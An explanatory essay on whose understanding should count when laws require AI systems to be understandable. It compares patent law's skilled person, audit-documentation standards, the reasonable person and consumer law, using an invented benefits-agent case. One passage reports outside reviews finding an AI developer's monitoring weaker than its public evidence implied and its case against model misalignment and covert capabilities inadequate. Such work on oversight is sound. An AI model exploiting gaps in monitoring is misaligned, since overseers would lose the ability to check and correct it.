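# Whose understanding counts when AI systems must be understandable to auditors and overseers

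## What a requirement to be understandable leaves open

Laws, technical standards and AI developers' own policies often require that an AI system be transparent, interpretable, explainable or understandable. The usual purpose is oversight, since people cannot properly check, correct or switch off a system, or contest its decisions, without some grasp of what it is doing. But drafters often don't say who has to understand the system. A judge may be unable to follow a technical log that an engineer can read, yet understand a leaflet that is too simple to help the engineer trace a fault. If the requirement doesn't specify the reader, two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it complies.

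The EU ratified one such text, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), the human-rights organisation behind the treaty. Article 8 requires transparency, which, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) on the treaty, means that a system's decision-making should be "understandable and accessible to appropriate artificial intelligence actors" and, where necessary, to relevant stakeholders. A few paragraphs later, the report widens the audience to "experts and non-experts alike". The drafters listed the reader's background among the things on which the means of transparency depend. They kept the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances change. That is a reasonable aim, but such general wording gives developers nothing to test against. Walke and colleagues, cited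 in *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), similarly found the rules in the EU's own AI Act too abstract to yield specific metrics.

### The vocabulary, and what an audit is

Transparency concerns the information people can get about a system. Interpretability concerns how easily a person can work out how the system gets from input to output. Explainability is the ability to tell someone why the system produced a particular output. A bank that scores loan applicants is being transparent if it publishes its scoring formula. If the formula has five weighted factors and a loan officer can work through it by hand, it is interpretable, at least to the officer. A note telling an applicant which factor led to the rejection is an explanation. If the bank instead used a large neural network and published all its parameters, that would be transparent in a sense, but almost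 no one could work out from them how the network scores applicants.

Official definitions of explainability and interpretability conflict. The Council of Europe's drafters tie explainability to *why* a system produced an output and interpretability to *how*. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is revising, reverses this: explainability concerns "how", interpretability concerns "why", and transparency concerns "what happened". Researchers disagree too. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that some think an interpretable model explains itself, some think explainable models are interpretable but not the reverse, and some use the two words interchangeably. The disagreement matters less here because each of these words implies a person who is supposed to understand something, and "understandable" is enough to cover that shared meaning.

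AI safety researchers use the narrower term *mechanistic interpretability* for the attempt to explain a neural network by the causal mechanisms inside it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that this project depends on the conjecture that the algorithms networks learn when they generalise are "human-understandable". The conjecture leaves open whether the human is a specialist with a year to spend and a cluster of computers or someone reading a letter at a kitchen table.

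An auditor gathers evidence on whether a system, or the organisation running it, meets stated requirements, and reports a finding. The auditor may work for the developer, an outside firm or a regulator. The international standards body ISO, quoted by NIST, defines the closely related term validation as confirmation, "through the provision of objective evidence", that a thing meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Objective evidence that a system is understandable is harder to gather than evidence that it keeps logs, because the auditor needs to know whom to test it on.

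### A relation between a system and a reader

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, put the reader into the definition itself. Let *m* be the model, let *h* be a function that represents how a given user reasons, and let τ be a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable for *h* if, for every input *x*,

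τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

On the left, the model computes an answer and τ translates it into the user's words. On the right, τ translates the input into the user's words and the user works out the answer unaided. In the paper's toy example, the objects are zeros and ones. The model receives (0, 0) and returns 1. τ translates the first input number as the answer to "is it a one?", the second as the answer to "is it red?", and the output as the answer to "is it even?". The model's output therefore translates to "even". The user learns that the object is not a one and not red, so it must be a zero, which is even, and this matches the model's answer. If the two answers match for every possible input, the model is fully interpretable for that user.

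The claim "this model is interpretable" is incomplete without an *h*, and someone who never learned what "even" means would make a different *h* and could get a different verdict on the same model. The routes may agree on most inputs and differ on the rest, so somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough. Nobody can check every input, since even a grid of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible settings, about 1.3 × 10^30. The paper compares this number with the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is far larger, but 2^100 is still too many to check. Barbiero and colleagues propose compressing the inputs into a much smaller set of concepts that the model and user share.

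The definition has a weakness for oversight, though, because it compares only results, so a user who reaches the model's answers by a different route still passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its steps also match the model's internal ones. Behavioural faithfulness may be enough for someone who only needs to predict next week's decisions, but probably not for someone looking for a hidden fault.

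In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) say the first step of design is to describe what counts as interpretable for a target entity, which might be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI. They then work through the case of a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time or computing power. Such a user may know the meaning of every term in a rule with a thousand conditions and still be unable to use it.

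Philosophers had reached the relational view by a different argument. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that intelligibility is "not an intrinsic property of a system", because it has value only as far as it helps particular people reach their goals. They sort people by those goals. With a face-recognition system, the person it identifies (an "Affectee") needs to know what would have changed the result, such as different lighting. The person running it on photographs (a "User") needs to know what an identification means and when to rely on it. An "Engineer" needs to know the architecture, the training data and the internal states. An Affectee who knows that a system computes x² − y² does not need to know which of the infinitely many possible algorithms it uses.

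Zhou and Danks accept the awkward consequence that a false statement can sometimes make a system *more* intelligible. A simplification that is wrong only in conditions the User never meets may help the User act well. This seems right for Users but much less so for auditors, whose work includes those conditions. Zhou and Danks give auditors no group of their own, though they say that others can add to their scheme. An auditor who wants to understand the inner workings counts as an Engineer, but one who wants only error rates fits none of the groups well.

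### One decision, four readers

Suppose a benefits office screens claims with an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software. The agent reads each form, compares it with payroll records, and releases the payment or holds the claim. (The example and its figures are invented.) Four readers have reason to understand the agent: the claimant, the caseworker who can release a held claim, an outside auditor, and an AI monitor (a second model that reads the agent's logs and raises alarms).

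A cleaner who earns €278 a week reports €1,112 for May. The agent puts her claim on hold and writes to her that her employer's records show €1,390, asking her to send her payslips for the month. She can use this letter because it explains why her claim is on hold and what to do next.

The auditor can do very little with the letter. The office's rules treat four weeks' pay as a month, but the agent adds up every payday in the calendar month, and this May had five, so it is holding the claims of everyone paid weekly. Nothing in the letter is false, and the auditor could read a hundred like it without finding the fault, because none of them includes how often the claimant is paid. A file with the agent's comparison rule and its hold rates by pay cycle would expose the error at once, but it would be useless to the cleaner. The caseworker needs a view of this one claim that makes the fifth payday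 hard to miss. The AI monitor could read every log in full, but it would need the four-week rule to detect anything wrong.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives a simpler example of the same split. A car's navigation system routes the car off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a report of an accident. An engineer can find the reason in the log of traffic messages, but an average driver cannot read the log and may need only a symbol on the map.

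Studies with real readers support the same conclusion. A model card is a short standard document on a model's purpose, data and test results. One interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure what the engineer's client would need. This is an interview remark and doesn't measure anyone's understanding. *Sibyl* (2021), a case study with child-welfare screeners, is closer to the caseworker's situation. The screeners asked for "risk and protective factors" in place of the model's "negative and positive features". They generally cared more about whether an explanation was accurate about the case than whether it described the model faithfully, while an auditor of the model would want the reverse.

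### Seven fields

The *reference overseer* is the person, team or machine, real or imagined, whose understanding decides whether a system counts as understandable. The label is descriptive, and no statute uses it. Engineers have already worked out much of what a description of the reference overseer should contain. Leue and colleagues compare four definitions of an explanation, each of which includes a target group or an addressee. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for safety-critical systems, asks developers to decide what to explain, when and to whom. Bohlender and Köhl add that something may be explainable to a person who has an hour but not to one who has a minute.

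These accounts are weaker on how *well* the reader must understand. Leue and colleagues first propose a definition in which an explanation need only contribute to understanding, which almost any relevant true sentence would do, though they then propose adding correctness. A legal duty needs a threshold for how well the reader must understand. With this threshold, a full description has seven fields, which the table fills in for the caseworker.

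| Field | What it states | Example: the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who or what the reader is | An employee of the benefits office |
| Knowledge | What the reader already knows | The benefit rules and two years of casework, but no statistics |
| Tools | What the reader can work with | The office's case software, without an AI assistant |
| Access to information | What the reader may see | The claim file and the agent's stated reasons, but not its internal parameters |
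| Time | How long the reader has | Ten minutes per claim |
| Task | What the reader must be able to do | Decide whether the agent was right to hold the claim |
| Pass mark | How well the reader must do it | Spot at least 90 of 100 wrongful holds, and overrule no more than 5 of 100 correct ones |

Changing one entry can reverse the verdict. A caseworker who finds the fifth payday in ten minutes may well miss it in two. The task needs particular care because people can feel that they understand when they don't, and can sometimes succeed without understanding. Bohlender and Köhl give the example of an engineer who receives a bug report that includes the fix. She can repair the program but may still have no idea what was wrong.

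### Why the law invents a reader

An office with many thousands of claimants could not practically fill in the fields for each actual reader. Its claimants range from people who read payroll tables for a living to people who cannot read the language of the letter. Bohlender and Köhl face the same difficulty with the driver who has never learned to read a map, so they test explanations against a *representative agent*, who has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group.

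Courts have long done something similar. Patent law uses a skilled person, an imagined practitioner of ordinary skill in a technical field, and negligence law compares what people did with what a reasonable person would have done. An invented person provides one standard for many cases, and people can know roughly what it is before they act. That matters for the developer of the benefits agent, who has to design its letters and logs long before anyone knows who will read them. The drawback is that somebody must decide how much the invented person knows and how careful they are, and that decision can determine the outcome of a case.

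A rule on AI oversight could settle whose understanding counts in five main ways. It could follow patent law and choose a skilled reader, someone trained to work through technical documentation. It could choose the ordinary person whom the system affects, here the claimant, or the staff who supervise the system, as Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act largely do. Because an agent can write more in a day than a caseworker could read in a year, a rule could also give the overseer AI tools, or leave much of the reading to a monitor. Or it could do without a reader and test only what the system does. A tester who thought to compare pay cycles would then find the weekly-paid claimants in the hold rates for May, even if no one understood the agent.

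## The case for a skilled reader

Few of the benefits office's claimants could read the agent's logs, and even a claimant who could would be an odd person to rely on for an audit. A writer who simplifies technical evidence for a general audience tends to remove details that an investigator needs. The letter to the cleaner, for example, left out how often her employer pays her, which was the fact that mattered. On this view, "understandable" should mean understandable to somebody competent to read the evidence, just as an X-ray is useful even if the patient can't interpret it.

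Cost is another reason to assume a skilled reader. Holbrook and Janis (2024), in *How the Supreme Court Ghosted the PHOSITA*, point out that patent law has never required inventors to explain their work so fully that a layperson could copy it. Doing so would be prohibitively expensive, and the public would gain little, because anyone who wants the background can find it elsewhere. For example, a patent on a new antibody need not start with the diphtheria research of 1890. A developer of AI agents could reasonably argue, on the same grounds, against having to explain what a database is.

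All this assumes that someone can say who counts as competent. Patent lawyers have been describing such a person for more than two centuries, and their work is the position's best resource.

### From the ordinary mechanic to ordinary creativity

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from making or using an invention. In the United States, the invention has to be new, useful and not obvious, and the patent has to explain it properly. Congress defined that explanation in terms of a skilled reader from the start. Holbrook and Janis note that the Patent Act of 1790 required a description good enough "to enable a workman or other person skilled in the art" to make the invention.

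A similar figure became the standard for judging obviousness in patent law in 1850. *The Ghost in the Patent System* (Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, 2022) follows other scholars in tracing the standard to *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood*, a Supreme Court case about a porcelain doorknob. The doorknob was new and useful, but the Court rejected the patent because "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business" could have produced it from existing knowledge. An invention had to be beyond what such a mechanic, who knew the trade but was not an inventor, would have managed.

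The Patent Act of 1952 put the mechanic into statute as the "person having ordinary skill in the art", where "art" means a technical field. American lawyers shorten this to PHOSITA. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court set out a procedure for applying the statute. A court determines what was already known in the field (the prior art), how the invention differs from it, and the level of ordinary skill in the field, then uses these findings to decide whether the invention was obvious. The level of skill matters because a difference that would defeat a novice may be routine for an engineer. But the Court barely used this step itself. It said that a person of ordinary skill "would immediately see that the thing to do was what Graham did", without explaining what that person knew.

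In *Environmental Designs v. Union Oil* (1983), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, listed six factors for determining the level of skill in a field: the inventor's education, the type of problems people in the field face, earlier solutions to those problems, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the education of people who work in the field. The court also said that the skilled person is not the judge, a layman, someone skilled in a remote field, or a genius in the field at hand.

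Most of these factors apply easily to AI auditing. Speed of innovation is harder to apply, because what a competent auditor of AI agents knew two years ago may be of little use now, and AI tools keep changing what an auditor can do in a day. Patent law handles this by fixing a date. Golden (2024), in *The Patent Act and the Artisan Perspective*, explains that under a 2011 reform both obviousness and the adequacy of the description now depend on the state of knowledge at about the time of filing. A reference overseer's knowledge also needs a date, because otherwise an unchanged file that failed last year could pass this year.

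In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court made the skilled person more capable, describing "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton" who can combine known parts, use common sense and work through a short list of predictable options. The skilled person is still partly an average and partly an ideal, because courts presume that this person knows all the relevant prior art, however obscure. One court pictured the inventor at work in his shop with the earlier documents "hanging on the walls around him".

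### Why enablement is closer to an audit

For an auditor's purposes, the patent-law requirement of *enablement* is a much better fit than the test for obviousness. Enablement requires a patent to describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it, so the test is whether the reader can do a task with the document. A court deciding obviousness asks what a skilled person could have come up with. That measures the inventor's achievement, and an auditor has no interest in whether the benefits agent was a clever invention.

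Courts allow the reader some trial and error, as long as it does not amount to "undue experimentation". In *In re Wands* (1988), the Federal Circuit gave eight factors for judging whether it does. Three concern the work left to the reader: how much experimentation is necessary, how much guidance the patent gives, and whether it includes working examples. The others are the nature of the invention, the state of the prior art, the skill of people in the field, how predictable the field is, and how much the inventor claims.

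Suppose the developer of the benefits agent gives the outside auditor a file that describes the check as "declared income against payroll income for the month". The auditor tries to reproduce the hold on the cleaner's claim. Four weeks at €278 come to €1,112, which is what she declared, so an agent using that figure would have paid her. A year's pay divided by twelve comes to about €1,205, which is not the agent's figure either. Five paydays come to €1,390, the figure in the agent's letter. Three attempts are hardly undue effort. If the auditor had to try hundreds of combinations of date rules, rounding and exemptions, a regulator could fairly say that the developer had left too much for the auditor to work out.

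The Supreme Court used almost that phrase in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had patented a whole class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies, arguably millions, defined by what they do. The patent gave the structures of 26 and two methods for finding others. The Court called the methods "little more than two research assignments" and ruled against Amgen on the principle that "the more one claims, the more one must enable". A developer who says that a file explains every hold is also claiming a lot. If the file contains 26 worked examples, all about people on monthly pay, an auditor could reproduce every one and learn nothing about the cleaner's case.

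The comparison fails in one respect, because someone who reads a patent wants the invention to work, while an auditor is looking for where the system goes wrong. A reader with a clear enough file could reproduce all the agent's holds, including those based on the five-payday rule, and never notice that the rule is a mistake. To notice, the auditor also needs the office's own four-week rule, which the developer may never have put in the file.

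### A skilled person who is several people

An engineer could recover the five-payday rule and see nothing odd in it, while a benefits lawyer would know at once that it was wrong but might never get through the logs. Patent law deals with this, at least for enablement, by letting the skilled person be a composite of several real people if making the invention takes knowledge from several disciplines. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen cite *In re Naquin* (1968) for this rule. In earlier work, Pedraza-Fariña proposed going further, with a "team having ordinary skill in the art" wherever teams are the norm.

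Someone still has to choose which experts count as skilled. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen see two relevant communities in *KSR*, car engineers and developers of sensor software, and they object that the Court adopted the car engineers' viewpoint without discussing the choice. They also studied 580 opinions and found no significant relationship between how far apart an invention's technical fields are and how much judges say about the skilled person. If judges took the problem seriously, one might expect them to say more when an invention joins distant fields.

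The composite is an imagined person who has both the engineer's knowledge and the lawyer's. A real team would find the pay-cycle fault only if the engineer mentioned paydays to the lawyer or the lawyer thought to ask. So a rule that allows a team should probably specify what its members must do together, such as recomputing a sample of claims side by side, as well as what qualifications they must hold.

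### The experienced auditor

Financial auditing also has a skilled reader, one whose job already involves checking other people's work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Its *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires that an auditor's working papers contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to determine who did the work, who reviewed it and when. A note defines this reader as someone who has a reasonable understanding of audit work and has studied the client's industry and the accounting and auditing issues it raises.

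The central phrase already appeared in the Federal Register (2004). The PCAOB drew on a US General Accounting Office standard for government audits when it drafted the proposal. ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, contains a similar test.

The condition about having no previous connection is worth copying because people who put a file together remember what it leaves out, so they are poor judges of whether a stranger could follow it. Under AS 1215, if someone later doubts that the auditors carried out a procedure, an oral explanation alone is not enough to show that they did, though it may clarify written evidence. The papers must also include any information the auditors found on significant matters that contradicts their final conclusions.

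AS 1215 applies to the auditor's own papers, not to the company's books, so in the running example it would apply first to what the outside auditor writes down. Suppose the auditor recomputes 200 of the agent's decisions, finds no errors, and reports that the agent follows the office's rules. The standard requires the auditor's papers to identify the items inspected, which the auditor can do by giving the source and the selection rule (one of the standard's examples is every 40th invoice from a stated starting number). A second auditor who reads the papers can see, without any access to the agent, that all 200 decisions came from April, when people on weekly pay had four paydays, and that the sample could not have exposed the fault.

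A regulator could extend the test to the developer's file by requiring that an experienced auditor who is new to the system be able to follow the file. The regulator would first have to settle some details that the test leaves unspecified, as a comparison with the seven specification fields shows.

| Field | Skilled reader in enablement | Experienced auditor in AS 1215 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A practitioner in the invention's field, or a composite of several | An auditor with no previous connection to the engagement |
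| Knowledge | The field's ordinary knowledge at the filing date | Audit activities, the company's industry, and its accounting and auditing issues |
| Tools | Not stated | Not stated |
| Access to information | The patent and the prior art | The audit documentation |
| Time | No fixed limit, but no undue experimentation | Not stated |
| Task | Make and use the invention | Understand the work and its conclusions, and determine who did and reviewed it, and when |
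| Pass mark | Success across everything the patent claims | "Sufficient information" for the task |

Neither model sets a numerical pass mark. This is workable for auditors partly because the people who judge the papers are auditors themselves. AS 1215 mentions inspection teams, supervisors and successor auditors among the likely readers. A judge in a patent case is usually not an engineer, and has to imagine what a skilled reader would understand.

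### How much work the skilled person does in court

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen tested whether that act of imagination has much effect. They searched an open database of US court opinions for those that mention both patents and the skilled person, and found 7,053. Trained coders read a random sample of 690, a little over half of them from appeals courts, and answered a fixed list of questions about each. On the 200 opinions that more than one coder read, the coders agreed about 90% of the time.

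The researchers then graded 500 opinions for how deeply the court engaged with the skilled person. Of these, 318 made at least one ruling about that person, most with little or no reasoning or evidence. In one example of the shallowest grade, the judges said they were "more than satisfied" that a skilled person could prepare interferon from the patent, without explaining why. About 12% of trial-court opinions and 6% of appellate ones offered some limited support. No more than 3% of either kind engaged deeply. The six *Environmental Designs* factors rarely appeared. The most cited factor, the type of problems people meet in the field, came up in just over 4% of the opinions that made such rulings.

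*KSR* made only a modest difference. Using an automated count, Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen found 1.45 references to the skilled person per thousand words in the five years before the decision and 1.68 in the five years after, a rise of about 16%. Two later Supreme Court decisions that commentators had expected to raise the skilled person's importance had no measurable effect. Litigants seem no more interested than judges. In 101 appeals whose briefs the researchers coded, the parties mentioned the skilled person 85% of the time, but only 12 briefs challenged how the lower court had treated the subject.

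This evidence is a problem for anyone who wants to write "understandable to a competent auditor" into an AI rule. If judges can name a reader and still decide much as they would have anyway, the phrase may change very little.

But the study doesn't quite establish that. Holbrook and Janis doubt that the length of a discussion measures the thought behind it, since a judge may weigh a lot of conflicting testimony and report the result in a sentence. Golden wonders how far the parties are responsible. Lawyers have limited pages and limited hours in court, and he easily found cases in which both sides agreed on the level of skill or accepted that it made no difference. The study also doesn't show how the same disputes would have ended under a lay standard.

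Golden's explanation is only a partial defence of the skilled person, though. If good lawyers seldom think the definition worth disputing, it probably doesn't decide many cases. He also gives a possible reason for this. If a court finds that the skilled person has a degree in mechanical engineering and four years' experience designing ploughs for tractors, a judge without that background has learned almost nothing about what the person knows or can readily do. Judges therefore rely on documents, such as earlier patents, and on experts who can point to documents. Holbrook and Janis add that negligence cases are easier in this respect, because jurors can usually put themselves in the place of a reasonable person, but not in that of an antibody researcher.

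Judges also seem to fall back on their own views. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen cite figures from Holte and Sichelman showing that the share of obviousness decisions relying on "common sense" rose from 3% before *KSR*, which approved the practice, to about 20% after it. *Amgen* is a more striking case, as Holbrook and Janis describe it. The Supreme Court compared Amgen's antibodies with the telegraph, the light bulb and a wood glue, but said little about whether an antibody researcher would find the two methods onerous or routine, which a skilled reader could have told the Court.

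So naming a reader constrains the decision-maker only weakly, and a list of credentials seems to constrain them least. The constraint should be tighter when the decision-maker belongs to the named group, as an audit inspector does, or when someone tests the file on real members of the group. A tribunal can also consider carefully who the reader is. Holbrook and Janis cite *Axionics v. Medtronic* (2021) as a good example, in which the US patent office's appeal board analysed the skilled person's identity at length after the parties had argued about it.

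### One skilled person or three

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen argue that the reasoning is so thin because courts have never settled whether the skilled person is a description of real practitioners or a device for serving the aims of patent law. The six factors suggest real practitioners, but courts also insist that the skilled person is not an inventor. In a field like biotechnology, most workers hold doctorates and could in principle invent something, so nobody could find the line between skilled person and inventor by observation. Courts also use the same skilled person for every purpose. In sampled opinions that dealt with both obviousness and enablement, the coders found no explicit distinction between the skilled person used for each.

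Their remedy is to use a different skilled person for each legal question. For obviousness, they want a working researcher, who has both the field's written knowledge and the tacit knowledge that people pick up in laboratories and seldom write down. For enablement, they propose a user of the invention, who depends almost entirely on what is in writing and so can fill fewer gaps. For deciding what a patent covers, they suggest an interpreter who can follow the field's results and explain them to others but could not run the experiments.

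Holbrook and Janis reply that science is not divided into people who innovate and people who only reproduce, and they can't imagine a jury keeping the two readers separate in one case. They also object that assuming the enablement reader lacks tacit knowledge is a policy choice, because it would force inventors to disclose more, and that Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen never defend that choice.

Golden doubts that separate readers would be worth the complication, but he notes that the statute's wording could allow them. The obviousness provision refers to "a person having ordinary skill", while the enablement provision refers to "any person skilled in the art". "Any" could mean that one very able reader is enough, or that even the least able skilled person must succeed. He prefers the second reading because he thinks a broad base of people who can make the invention is safer than a small elite.

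The replies seem right for patents, at least on practicality. The case for a reader who lacks tacit knowledge is stronger in AI audits. An outside auditor has never worked with the developer's engineers, who may all know that "month" in the file means every payday in the calendar month, though none of them wrote it down. If a regulator assumed the auditor had that knowledge, the developer could pass with a file that only its own staff could use. Golden's puzzle also applies to AI audits. "Understandable to any qualified auditor" might refer to the best auditor in the country or to the weakest one with a licence, and a drafter should say which.

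### What the skilled reader may see

Even a very able reader can judge only the evidence available. Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks its models pose, with some material removed. The public version of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument in numbered claims, including one that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own internal use of the models.

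Three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also rated Anthropic's monitoring as weaker than the public evidence implied, because of examples the company had kept out of the public version.

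The reviewers' skill was the same whichever version they read, but access to some examples changed their judgement of the monitoring. An equally skilled reader with only the public report would have had grounds for a more favourable view, and no obvious way to discover that it was too favourable.

Their own access was fairly narrow, since they worked from the internal report alone, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. For a March 2026 review of an earlier report, METR (2026) had received passages missing from the public version, and the company had answered more than two dozen of its questions. Asking questions helps a reader a great deal, but the next reader will not know the answers unless somebody puts them in the file, which is the problem AS 1215 guards against.

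In November METR reported on a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, for which it had much deeper access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a real concern in a competitive field. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

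More access did not produce certainty either, because much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", according to METR. The access still allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic on a specific point. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

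METR's published assessment would fail the experienced auditor's test, because an expert with no connection to the work could not retrace it from the public text. The full file might pass if a second expert could read it under the same duty of confidentiality. For the benefits agent, a similar rule would entitle the outside auditor to see the comparison rule and the hold rates by pay cycle, and would let another auditor read the same file afterwards.

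## The case for the ordinary affected person

When an AI agent puts a cleaner's benefits payment on hold, she has to decide whether to accept the hold or dispute it. On this view, the benefits office owes her reasons she can use to make that decision, so her understanding sets the standard. Even if every auditor could understand the agent, it would fail that standard if the people it makes decisions about could not understand those decisions.

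Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes the political case for explaining decisions to the people they affect. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to power that others are using it rightfully, and an accurate system can lack it. Abiri relies on Tyler's research on procedural justice, which found that people more readily accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when authorities explain them in terms they can understand. Without an explanation, a correct decision can look arbitrary. Abiri doesn't ask for a technical account of every output. Where explaining each decision isn't feasible, an authority could publish stable principles on what the system is for and what it will not do, send short, plain letters when the consequences are serious, and offer a predictable way to get a second look.

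Belief is a weak basis for oversight, though, because it can be mistaken. The cleaner might accept the hold just because the letter was polite and quoted a precise figure. Her ability to contest the decision is a better basis. She knows that she is paid weekly and that she counted four weeks, and staff at the office may not have connected those facts. She also has more reason than anyone else to look for a mistake in her claim.

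The argument applies best to single decisions. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) distinguish legal duties that concern one decision from those that concern a whole model. A rejected loan applicant wants to know why she was rejected, while someone responsible for a product's safety may need to know how the model behaves in general. Few people who argue for the ordinary affected person would want an agent's source code rewritten so that claimants could understand it.

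### The reasonable person

The law uses its best-known ordinary person, the reasonable person, to judge what people do, not what they understand. Lawyers usually trace this standard to the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack close to his neighbour's cottages. Over five weeks people warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down.

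Menlove's lawyers argued that he had used his own best judgement and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal answered that liability would then be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and the court held Menlove to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence. A developer who sincerely thought the cleaner's letter was clear would be in much the same position. In American negligence cases, ordinary people also apply the standard, since a jury typically decides whether someone behaved unreasonably. Jaeger notes this in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* before testing how lay people make that decision.

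Courts adjust the "reasonable person" for some differences between people. In *Mullin v. Richards* (1998), two 15-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers when one ruler snapped and a fragment injured one girl's eye. The English Court of Appeal asked what an ordinary 15-year-old would have foreseen, and decided that the other girl was not liable. A blind pedestrian must be as careful as a reasonable blind person, and a surgeon must operate as well as a competent surgeon. But American courts generally make no allowance for an adult's mental disability, and English courts expect a learner driver to drive as well as an experienced one.

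These rules aren't entirely consistent. Courts seem readiest to adjust for traits that are easy to verify, such as age or blindness, and reluctant to make an injured stranger bear the loss caused by someone else's inexperience.

The ordinary person would have a different role in a rule on AI explanations than in negligence law. In negligence, the court compares the defendant with a reasonable person, so assuming that this person is less able makes the standard easier for the defendant to meet. If a rule requires the office to give explanations that an ordinary claimant can understand, assuming a less able claimant makes the standard harder for the office to meet. The office would therefore probably prefer to imagine a fairly clever claimant.

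### Shoppers and patients

Consumer law already treats the ordinary person as an audience. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a German company sold "six-grain" eggs, although the six grains made up only 60% of the hens' feed. The EU's top court told national judges to consider what an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" would expect. Judges can usually determine this expectation themselves, though they may order a survey or an expert report in a difficult case.

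*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes the first case in which a national court asked whether this figure should change because real people are less rational. An Italian bank had offered customers insurance at the same time as a loan. The insurance was optional and covered risks unrelated to the loan, but the Italian competition authority found that customers widely saw the two as a single offer. It fined the bank €4.7 million.

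The EU judges kept the average consumer as the standard in their 2024 ruling but accepted that cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement) can impair this consumer's decisions. To find a commercial practice unfair because of such a bias, a national court has to establish that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. The standard still excludes someone "very credulous or naïve".

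Two points in the case law that Hinrichs and De Hert review are useful for AI. In technical sectors, the average consumer may be unable to understand all the details of an offer without clear and sufficient information. A seller who discloses everything can still mislead by overemphasizing some parts. A letter that printed the employer's figure in bold and the number of paydays in a footnote might be misleading for that reason.

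The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, took a more flexible approach in its 1983 policy statement on deception. The commission asks how a claim would affect consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances or, if the seller targets a specific group, a reasonable member of that group. If a company markets a cure to terminally ill people, the commission considers how an ordinary terminally ill person, who may be especially susceptible to exaggeration, would understand the claim. It judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The statement also sets a rough threshold, since a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers. For the benefits agent, the relevant group would be people who claim benefits, many of whom are short of money and some of whom are ill.

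Medicine is a closer comparison, because patients, like claimants, need information to make their own decisions. In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire* (2015), the mother had diabetes, which created a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk, partly because she thought women who knew about it would choose a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

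Under the earlier approach, a doctor who didn't mention a risk was usually not liable if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, so doctors decided what the patient needed to know. The UK Supreme Court changed the test. A risk is now material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she can't be expected to grasp.

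The second half of that test uses what the expert already knows about the individual. The benefits office has the cleaner's payroll records, so it could hardly claim it had no way of knowing that the number of paydays would matter to her.

### What data protection law asks for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to tell people how their data is used in an "intelligible" form and in "clear and plain language". According to guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018, an average member of the intended audience should be able to understand the information. An organisation that deals with working professionals can therefore assume more knowledge than one that deals with children, and it can test the text on a panel of users if it is unsure.

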